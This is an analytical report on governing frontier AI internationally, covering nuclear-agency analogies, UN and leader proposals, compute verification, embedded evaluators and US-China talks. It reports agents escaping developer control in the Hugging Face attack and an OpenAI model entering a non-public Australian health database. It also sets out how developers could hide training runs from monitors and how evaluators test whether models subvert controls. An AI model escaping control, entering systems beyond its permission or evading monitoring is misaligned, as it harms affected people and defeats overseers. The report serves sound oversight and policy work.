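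The failure of the Baruch Plan is weak evidence that a milder agency would have succeeded in 1946. The plan may have failed because it demanded too much. It would have let foreigners run key industries inside the Soviet Union and punish it by majority vote, in a UN where the United States had much more support. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in 1945, and might have rejected any plan that left him without one.

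The Baruch Plan is useful mainly as a warning about the order of steps. The United States asked the Soviet Union to accept controls while it kept its own lead until the end. China would have a similar reason to refuse a plan that required it to admit inspectors while American companies kept their best models and Washington kept its export controls. The veto would also cause trouble again. An AI agency could report the United States or China to the Security Council, but either government, as a permanent member, could block sanctions against itself.

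### What corresponds to uranium

Advanced chips are the input to a frontier model that most resembles fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb requires. Few companies can make them, a frontier training run uses tens of thousands, and the data centres that house them are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling. An AI inspectorate would have very little else to count, and Ho and colleagues think that major AI projects' reliance on large amounts of computing power could make them easier to track.

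A careful inventory can reveal that fissile material has been stolen, but it cannot prove that nobody has copied a trained model. Stealing plutonium leaves the owner with less of it, while a thief can copy a model's parameters and leave the original untouched. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. An agency could still protect models by requiring strong security at the companies that hold them.

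The amount of computing power that a dangerous model requires also falls over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that continued, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $1 million in six years. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has not fallen nearly as fast. An AI agency would have to keep lowering its threshold and inspect more and more sites, or it would miss more and more dangerous projects.

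Supporters of an AI inspectorate can reply that it would be useful even if it worked only for a limited time. The first model with a new dangerous ability will probably come from one of the largest data centres, because better methods take time to bring the cost down. Watching those sites would give governments a few years' warning before the ability became cheap to reproduce. The warning would help most where defenders can catch up, which Fist and Khan think is more likely in cybersecurity than in biology.

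Nuclear inspectors also have a fairly clear physical line between peaceful and military material. Most power reactors run on uranium in which less than 5% is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while weapons typically use about 90%. AI has no such line, because a model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or a criminal exploit them with the same parameters. Inspectors would need to examine how a developer tested and controlled a model as well as how much computation went into it, which is closer to the work of an aviation or medicines regulator.

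An AI agency's inspectors would have to work faster than the IAEA's. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium within about a month. The Hugging Face attack was over within a week, so a monthly visit could have missed it entirely. Evaluators embedded in AI companies might have noticed it, but the companies would have to trust them with commercial secrets.

The hardest difference to overcome is political. The 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons and choose which inspections of their civilian plants to accept. The IAEA mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons. Almost all frontier AI is in the United States and China, so an AI agency would have to begin with the two states most able to refuse inspection. For this purpose, the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States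 and the Soviet Union inspected each other, is a better precedent than the IAEA.

### The UN's advisers in 2024

An advisory body set up by UN Secretary-General António Guterres considered the case for an agency in its September 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, but did not recommend creating one at that time. The advisers thought that states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if AI's risks became more serious and more concentrated. They also thought that a response begun only after a threat had appeared might come too late, because AI systems work quickly and are difficult to understand. They therefore recommended regular scientific assessments and talks between governments, so that a threat would not take the world by surprise.

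*A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the report with moving the discussion from principles to institutions. The report helped bring about the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026.

The advisers' caution was reasonable in 2024, when governments disagreed about the danger and nobody had worked out what inspectors would check. But the advisers gave no measure of "more serious" and did not say who would decide when AI had reached that point. The companies' promises to pause left out the same things. The condition is arguably now met, since the UN's panel believes that agents escaped their developer's control in July and only a handful of companies build such systems.

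### The proposals of autumn 2026

On 16 September 2026 Ivonne A-Baki, one of eight candidates to succeed António Guterres as UN Secretary-General, called for states to regulate AI like nuclear weapons. She is a diplomat for Ecuador and Lebanon, and Tonga nominated her. Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), which carries her interview with the news agency AFP, reports that she considered an agreement between the United States and China essential. She admitted that paralysis in the Security Council was a problem, but would not commit to changing which states have a veto.

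A-Baki did not propose an agency in the interview, and her comparison with nuclear weapons leaves open what kind of rules she wants, because those weapons are subject to several kinds. The 1970 treaty bars most states from having them, agreements between Washington and Moscow limited how many each could keep, and a 2017 treaty bans them for the states that join. Applied to AI, the first approach would restrict it to a few states, the second would cap it, and the third would ban it.

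Five days later, Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, together wrote a more definite proposal, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The week before, after an Anthropic researcher publicly warned about the pace of AI development, Støre had told the news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports that he was already in close contact with other leaders about AI.

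*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published in full by the President of the Republic of Finland, asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed it at the launch. They included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore, and the presidents of Kenya and South Africa.

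This institution would be weaker than the one OpenAI described in 2023. It would "enable" verification, which could mean that states or private evaluators do the checking. When a model crossed a threshold, the institution would call a meeting of governments, but it could not stop the developer from training or using the model. The governments could agree to slow AI development, but the text includes no request that they do so.

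| Proposal | What the agency could do | If a state or company refuses | Power over the pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2018 | Issue non-binding guidelines and standards | Nothing happens at first | None |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Inspect, audit, test and restrict deployment above a threshold | Not stated | Could back a yearly limit on capability growth |
| Ho and colleagues, 2023: governance organisation | Set standards, help states apply them, perhaps monitor | Other states might refuse its AI or withhold computing power | Only if the standards require delay |
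| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | Certify states whose rules meet the standard | The state loses markets, and perhaps its supply of chips | Only if the standards require delay |
| Stubb and Støre, 2026 | Set standards, enable verification, convene states | Not stated | States could agree on limits when they meet |

Most frontier AI comes from countries whose leaders did not sign. Quadratín's *Plantean ante la ONU crear organismo internacional para supervisar la IA* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea did not join at first. The signatories could still set up a body among themselves and use access to their markets to pressure the rest. Germany, Spain and the Netherlands have some influence as buyers of AI, particularly if the whole European Union acts with them.

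Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy thinks an IAEA for AI is unlikely. Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) quotes him as saying that calls for a comprehensive ban make political sense, but that those making them have to explain how anyone would verify it, which he considers technically almost impossible. His reasons are that governments may keep the most advanced work secret, and that AI has a huge number of users, spreads quickly and can be built into many civilian and military systems. He also considers the Pentagon's position an important factor.

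Most of these are good reasons why no agency could supervise every use of AI. They are weaker objections to an agency that watches only the largest training runs, because the number of users does not affect how many frontier data centres exist. But secrecy is a problem for any agency. If a government trained a powerful model at a hidden military site, inspectors who visited only declared sites would miss it, as they missed much of Iraq's programme.

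Other critics think the proposal does too little. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre welcomed the leaders' calls at the UN in *Statement* (2026) but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions. Guterres has since tried to set a one-year deadline for a framework to manage AI risk. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), he suggested in November that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he wants "credible and independent oversight" to back the framework, and that he compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which people trust because governments held their makers to account.

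A year would be very fast. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic energy agency to the UN in December 1953, and its statute took effect in July 1957, after the United States and the Soviet Union had both agreed to join. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to persuade the United States and China.

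## Checking compliance: chips, data centres and inspectors

Whether Guterres's successor wins support for a new agency or Washington and Beijing agree to check each other directly, inspectors would need something to measure. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe two tasks for inspectors. They have to confirm that the computing a developer declares follows the rules, and that the developer has declared all of it. The second task means accounting for all the chips in known data centres and ruling out hidden ones.

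Anthropic warned in June that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". It added that earlier inspection regimes took decades to build and that the world does not have that long. How easily a developer could conceal a run depends mostly on the run's size.

### The size of a training run

On chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

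A developer could train a model on 29,000 chips in 100 days. With 1,000 chips, the same run would take about eight years, and the model would be long out of date by the end. Anyone who wants a competitive model therefore has to use tens of thousands of chips at once.

That many chips need a lot of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts, so 29,000 would draw about 29 megawatts day and night, roughly as much as 24,000 American homes. The developer also has to buy, house and cool the chips, and each step leaves evidence.

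### Shavit's design

Much of the later work builds on a proposal from 2023. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model), imagined a developer that would break the rules only if it could still appear to comply. Inspectors would catch it by combining three kinds of record:

- **On the chip:** Built-in software occasionally saves a fingerprint of the part of the model in the chip's memory. The fingerprint is a short code that would change if the model changed.
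- **At the data centre:** The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors match the fingerprints to a transcript, then repeat part of the training to confirm that it really produces those versions.
- **In the supply chain:** Governments track chips from the factory onward, so that nobody can collect a large number in secret.

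Inspectors could check how much computation a model took, what kind of data went into it and how well it scored on agreed tests. With suitable cryptography, the developer could prove all this without handing over its model or data.

They would need to examine only a random sample of chips. If a fraction f of a country's chips took part in a forbidden run, the chance that a sample of n chips misses it is about

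(1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose a country has registered a million chips and 29,000 of them were used for the forbidden run. Inspectors who examine 160 chips have a 99% chance of picking at least one of the 29,000. If the run used only 1,000 chips, they would have to examine about 4,600 for the same chance.

The sampling works only if the register is complete and the chips record their activity accurately. Shavit acknowledged that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might never locate some of them. His system leaves out small training runs and personal computers, and it cannot stop anyone from copying a finished model. He presented the design as a set of engineering problems for others to solve.

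Later proposals add more sources of evidence, which differ in how much access they require and how soon governments could use them.

| Source of evidence | What it can show | What the inspected side gives up | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Commercial information about orders and customers | Feasible for new chips; incomplete for old ones |
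| Registration and inspection of data centres | Where the chips are | Access to buildings | Ready, but labour-intensive |
| Satellite images | Large sites that nobody has declared | Nothing | Ready for sites above about 10 megawatts |
| Power records | Sites with a constant heavy load | Utilities' customer data | Ready for large sites, with the utilities' help |
| Declared training runs, with technical checks | What the chips computed | Records of code, data and models, preferably encrypted | Mostly still in research |
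| Embedded evaluators | How a company trains, tests and uses its models | Access to internal systems and staff | Pilots since October 2026 |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and false declarations | Control over what staff disclose | Ready, with uncertain results |

### Counting and tracing chips

The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced AI chips and dominates the process of joining them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these companies could count every new chip and follow it to a registered data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production as a last resort. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this the more tractable part of the problem, but they assessed only whether it is technically possible, not whether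 Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would agree.

Existing chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips might remain unaccounted for after further investigation. A million chips could carry out more than 30 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at the same time. They are probably scattered among too many owners for anyone to use them that way, but nobody can currently prove this.

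An inspector can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only about 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for the largest sites.

### Finding and visiting data centres

Developers would declare their data centres, and inspectors would visit to count the chips and check serial numbers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections as possible today, because they need no new technology. The inspections are labour-intensive, however, and do not provide continuous monitoring.

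A video call would be cheaper than an in-person inspection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a scheme in which company staff would use a call to show American officials or accredited auditors the outside of the building, the server rooms and the equipment labels. Because a company can stage a video more easily than a visit, the paper proposes calls as a possible follow-up to an earlier in-person inspection.

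Neither method helps with undeclared data centres. Satellites can find large ones without anyone's permission, mainly because sites above about 10 megawatts need conspicuous cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an automated classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. They admit that one small study isn't enough to establish where the limit lies, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days needs a site about three times as large as the smallest that satellites can reliably detect.

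Electricity records provide a second check, since a data centre, unlike most commercial buildings, uses nearly the same amount of power at every hour. Bitcoin mines and some factories do too, so investigators would have to rule those out.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a determined government could hide facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A facility with 10,000 chips would have a third of the number the 100-day run requires.

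### Confirming what the chips did

From outside, a data centre training a new model looks like one serving customers. Shavit pointed out that training a beneficial model and training a dangerous one can require identical hardware and differ only in code and data. Inspectors therefore need evidence of what the chips are computing.

Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to check compliance. Security features inside the chips could record what the chips do. Devices on the cables between chips could intercept data and compare it with what the developer declared. Sensors could measure physical signals, such as power use, to estimate how much computing took place.

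The last method works like an audit. Suppose a registered site has 30,000 chips, which can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If the developer declares jobs that add up to 2.5 × 10²⁵, it has to explain the missing 6 × 10²⁴. But if the sensors are accurate only to within 10%, the developer could leave about 3 × 10²⁴ operations undeclared every month without being detected. Over a year, that would add up to more than a third of a 10²⁶-operation run.

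Both sides would also have to vet the monitoring equipment, because China would not rely on a device built by American engineers, or the United States on one built by Chinese engineers. To make this easier, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a whole cluster and the outside world at a single point, so that inspectors need not monitor each chip. Someone would still have to check this raw evidence against the declarations.

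Baker and colleagues think all the technical problems they identify have plausible solutions, but they expect that developers could get round the chip-based and device-based methods until researchers have made substantial progress. They published that judgement in July 2025, and work since then has consisted largely of designs. They also point out that proving a model used fewer than a given number of operations does not prove the model is safe. A monitoring system this thorough could itself leak secrets or concentrate power, which is one reason they would limit it to projects that use thousands of chips for months.

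### Whistleblowers and intelligence

People can report violations that instruments miss, and governments could start asking them to do so now. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30% of the money it collects from offenders. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

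The more people work on a secret project, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If each of 200 staff independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. For a project with 20 staff, it is 18%. The true chance is probably lower, because real employees don't act independently and a government would choose loyal ones for a secret project. It would also fall as AI takes over more of the work, since the project would need fewer people.

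A tip is useful only if inspectors can follow it up. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and the host has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no country has ever used this power. Governments may hesitate to accuse a rival on evidence they can't publish, and they would have the same difficulty under an AI treaty. Intelligence agencies would watch for violations whatever the treaty said, but other countries can't easily check an agency's claims.

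### What happens when the threshold has to fall

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and better methods improve efficiency threefold a year, close to the rate that Ho and colleagues cited. The site that a developer needs for the same model then shrinks quickly:

| Years from now | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips needed for 100 days | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
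| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 120 | 0.1 |

After one year, the run is at the limit of what satellites can reliably detect. After five, it draws no more power than a mid-size commercial customer, of which there are millions. Faster and more efficient chips would shrink it further.

If an agency left its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, three years later a developer that stayed just below it could build a model that would take 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations today. A lower threshold would cover many more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

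Of the treaty proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four set a compute limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. If the compute needed for a given ability falls at the assumed rate, a treaty that began with the loosest of these limits would need the strictest within about six years to keep covering the same abilities. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that enforcement will fail first at finding hidden computing capacity. Tracking new chips and monitoring known sites are less vulnerable, because inspectors follow each chip whatever the threshold. This is a reason to start the chip register early, while a dangerous training run still needs a large building.

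The threefold rate depends on how much research people and AI systems do. A treaty that also limited research could slow the fall, but someone would then have to check that researchers were keeping to the limits.

### Why automated research is harder to check

Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing, but inventing a better method often does not. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100 chips to produce about half of them. The corresponding figure for total computation is around 10²¹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the training run above. Eight H100s can perform that many operations in less than four days. Scher knows of no method that would reliably find every cluster that small.

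But a secret research group would eventually need larger experiments, which are easier to notice. Many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, and some of the most important innovations show their full benefit only at scale. Researchers disagree about how much the shortage of computing power holds back AI research, so nobody knows how much a limit on large experiments would slow it.

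Today an AI research project needs rare experts as well as chips. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of these experts matter, few enough for governments to interview or monitor. Once AI systems can do the research, a violator will need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Research done this way leaves almost no distinctive trace, because a model writing training code for its successor does the same kind of computing, on the same machines, as a model writing software for a customer. Inspectors cannot tell them apart using satellites or power meters.

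Inspectors could read what the models write, or have another AI system screen it and report only suspected violations. This would cover only registered chips, and a developer would find it hard to prove that nothing had escaped the screening. The screening system would also have to be more reliable than the model that helped investigators read the Hugging Face transcripts. However, Scher points out that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

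He lists 28 possible methods but is unsure whether they would be enough. One of the more promising is to review the code of every large training run for unfamiliar techniques. A secret group might still invent a technique, but it could not use it on any of the large registered clusters without revealing it.

The difficulty affects some limits much more than others. Inspectors could check Wenger's cap on data centre capacity largely from outside. To check Larsen and Dean's 15% cap on research computing, they could count the computing power, but they would first have to know what each job was for. To check Amodei's waiting period, they would need to know which version of a model had done which piece of work, and only someone inside the company could find that out.

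### Embedded evaluators in practice

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model shortly before its release, as outsiders used to do, is not enough. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, and a test of the finished model reveals little about how the company monitors its own use of AI.

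Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR had begun work under such an arrangement. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues. METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model design. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a deletion was justified.

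#### The comparison with banks

Amodei and Anthropic compare this to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks to spot dangerous risks early. Both arrangements involve daily access, but the powers are very different. A bank examiner works for a government agency that can order the bank to change course, and the bank can't ask the examiner to leave.

Gyges (2026) made this objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* a month before the details came out, arguing that METR had too few staff, that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it granted, and that the two organisations were too close. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

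The October terms partly address this. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not pay METR, which also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. But six people is a small team for a company of Anthropic's size, and Anthropic can still end the arrangement. The legislation Amodei proposed in November would remove that last weakness by making evaluators compulsory.

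Legal authority doesn't guarantee results either. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified some of the bank's problems but had not made it fix them quickly enough. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that evaluations at AI companies may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions.

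#### OpenAI's narrower version

Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes something more limited. Four organisations each have a defined task:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months, to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether the company would notice.
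- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and plans a separate test of the company's monitoring.
- **Transluce** has six weeks to review the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception.
- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that this falls far short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee outside an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that the industry has no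 standards for such work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

OpenAI's publication rules are also tighter than Anthropic's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations and the work, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

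For a coordinated limit, the more important gap is in what the assessments cover. OpenAI's four assessments cover how its models behave and how well it monitors them. As OpenAI describes them, none measures how fast the company is progressing or how much computing power it spends on research, so they could not confirm that it was keeping to a waiting period or a cap. Anthropic's terms look more suitable. METR has already estimated the company's rate of progress from internal data, although Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. A Chinese official reading that estimate would have to take METR's word for it, and would probably ask for inspections by a body that China had helped to choose.

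## What governments have accepted so far

No international AI agency exists, and neither the United States nor China has agreed to let foreigners inspect its AI companies. Governments have accepted weaker arrangements for studying AI, discussing it, notifying another government of an incident, auditing developers or, in a few cases, restraining them.

### Studying the evidence

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published the September brief on the Hugging Face attack, has 40 members. The General Assembly appoints them for three years as individuals, not as government delegates, and no more than two may come from the same country. Under the resolution that created it in August 2025, the panel reviews existing research and writes a yearly report. The panel may describe AI's risks and benefits in the report but may not tell governments what to do about them.

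The panel cannot require a company to hand over records, so its account of an incident depends on what the company, and the investigators the company lets in, choose to disclose. The panel also does not cover military AI, although a government that wanted to evade a future limit might well do so in a military laboratory.

The United States opposed even this modest body. When the General Assembly voted on its members in February 2026, 117 states were in favour, including China, and only the United States and Paraguay were against. American diplomats argued that the UN was exceeding its mandate, but two American scientists joined the panel.

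### Talking

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all 193 UN members. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet in New York in 2027. Each session ends with a summary by the co-chairs, so governments can attend without negotiating a text or promising anything.

The UN took years to get this far. As Stokel-Walker recounts, Guterres convened his advisory body in 2023, and all member states committed to closer cooperation in the Global Digital Compact in 2024. The Dialogue held its first session 22 months after the Compact.

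The Security Council has more authority, because its resolutions can bind every UN member. On 23 September 2026 it held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France held the Council's presidency that month. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France justified the meeting by arguing that AI makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would make AI a matter of international security and therefore the Council's business.

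At a UN Security Council briefing, Altman and Amodei said that the risks of AI now required governments to act together and that companies could not simply regulate themselves, according to *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks, Urge Global Standards* (Swartz, 2026). Bengio warned of AI that escapes human control, a danger he said no country could contain alone. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China, by contrast, called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). At a briefing, the Council hears speakers and need not decide anything.

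China has also launched its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai, and it was launched a year later. The 2025 proposal aimed to encourage joint innovation, help poorer countries catch up, and align national rules and technical standards. It included no power to inspect developers or limit training. The organisation could still matter if many countries adopt its standards. But the United States is unlikely to join a Chinese-led body while it rejects global governance in general, and a forum without it cannot slow the leading companies.

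#### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held one meeting on AI under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that they agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold new talks. Former American officials told Chow that such talks would give the United States valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. China can presumably learn as much about the United States.

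China's commerce ministry says the first US-China dialogue on AI took place in September, during the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Holding AI talks alongside trade talks helps because the officials already meet regularly, but a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt the AI talks.

After Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the next round would be in November. On 10 November, in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The aim was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US Treasury Secretary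 Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan includes no commitment to slow development.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. By 17 November, the day before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, neither government had announced a date. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met there two days later, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no separate session between officials. Xinhua reports that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control.

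BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed on "minimum guardrails". The Chinese account does not mention any, and BigGo Finance does not say what they are. By Trump's account, the article adds, he and Xi talked about superintelligence without going into what the word means. The two governments are some way from agreeing on a limit because they have not settled on a definition.

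### Notifying each other

The incident channel is the most concrete result of the September summit. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make relations more durable (quoted in Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

The two governments have not said publicly which incidents they must report, who will staff the channel, or what either side should do after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

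Governments reached a fuller agreement on nuclear accidents. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, they adopted a convention on early notification. It requires a state to give notice if an accident has released, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety. The notice must include details such as the time, place and probable cause. Washington and Beijing acted faster, about two and a half months after the Hugging Face attack, but they have not published which incidents require notice or what a notice must contain.

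A case from the same summer shows why the trigger matters. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government database of health statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any individual patient's records. Australia's prime minister disclosed the intrusion on 23 September, the day of the Security Council meeting.

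If the database had been Chinese and the channel had already existed, Washington would have had to report the intrusion under a rule covering any unauthorised entry into the other country's systems, but could have stayed silent under one covering only serious damage. If it had stayed silent, Chinese investigators who found the intrusion themselves might have blamed American intelligence. The Hugging Face attack was much more alarming than the database intrusion, but a rule limited to the other country's systems would not have covered it because Hugging Face is based in New York.

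The US government also can't report incidents it doesn't know about. A California law gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, which is longer than the Hugging Face attack lasted. An international reporting channel therefore needs a domestic rule that requires companies to tell their own government quickly.

EconoTimes also cites Kyle Chan of Brookings, who thinks cooperation could begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, though distrust may hold it back. Notification and such exchanges might reduce the risk of a crisis, but they would not slow AI training.

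### Auditing developers

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September goes further than the international arrangements in one respect, because it covers what happens inside companies. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

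1. The company monitors a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. This covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and whether the model breaks into systems in ways nobody intended.
2. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

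This structure resembles how banks manage risk, and it addresses a real weakness in how companies handle safety warnings. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, an internal team that raised such a warning would also report to the board committee.

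But the reports stay inside the company, as none of the four layers requires it to tell the government, its rivals or the public what an auditor found. The accord also creates no new legal duties. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, treated it as a success in its own right.

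The audits also do not measure pace. A company could double its rate of progress and still pass all four layers if its monitoring kept working. The assessors Anthropic and OpenAI admitted in the autumn could serve as the third layer.

The European Union has the strongest auditing powers of any group of states. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, an amount of computation that 29,000 modern chips would perform in about ten days. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking these rules. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

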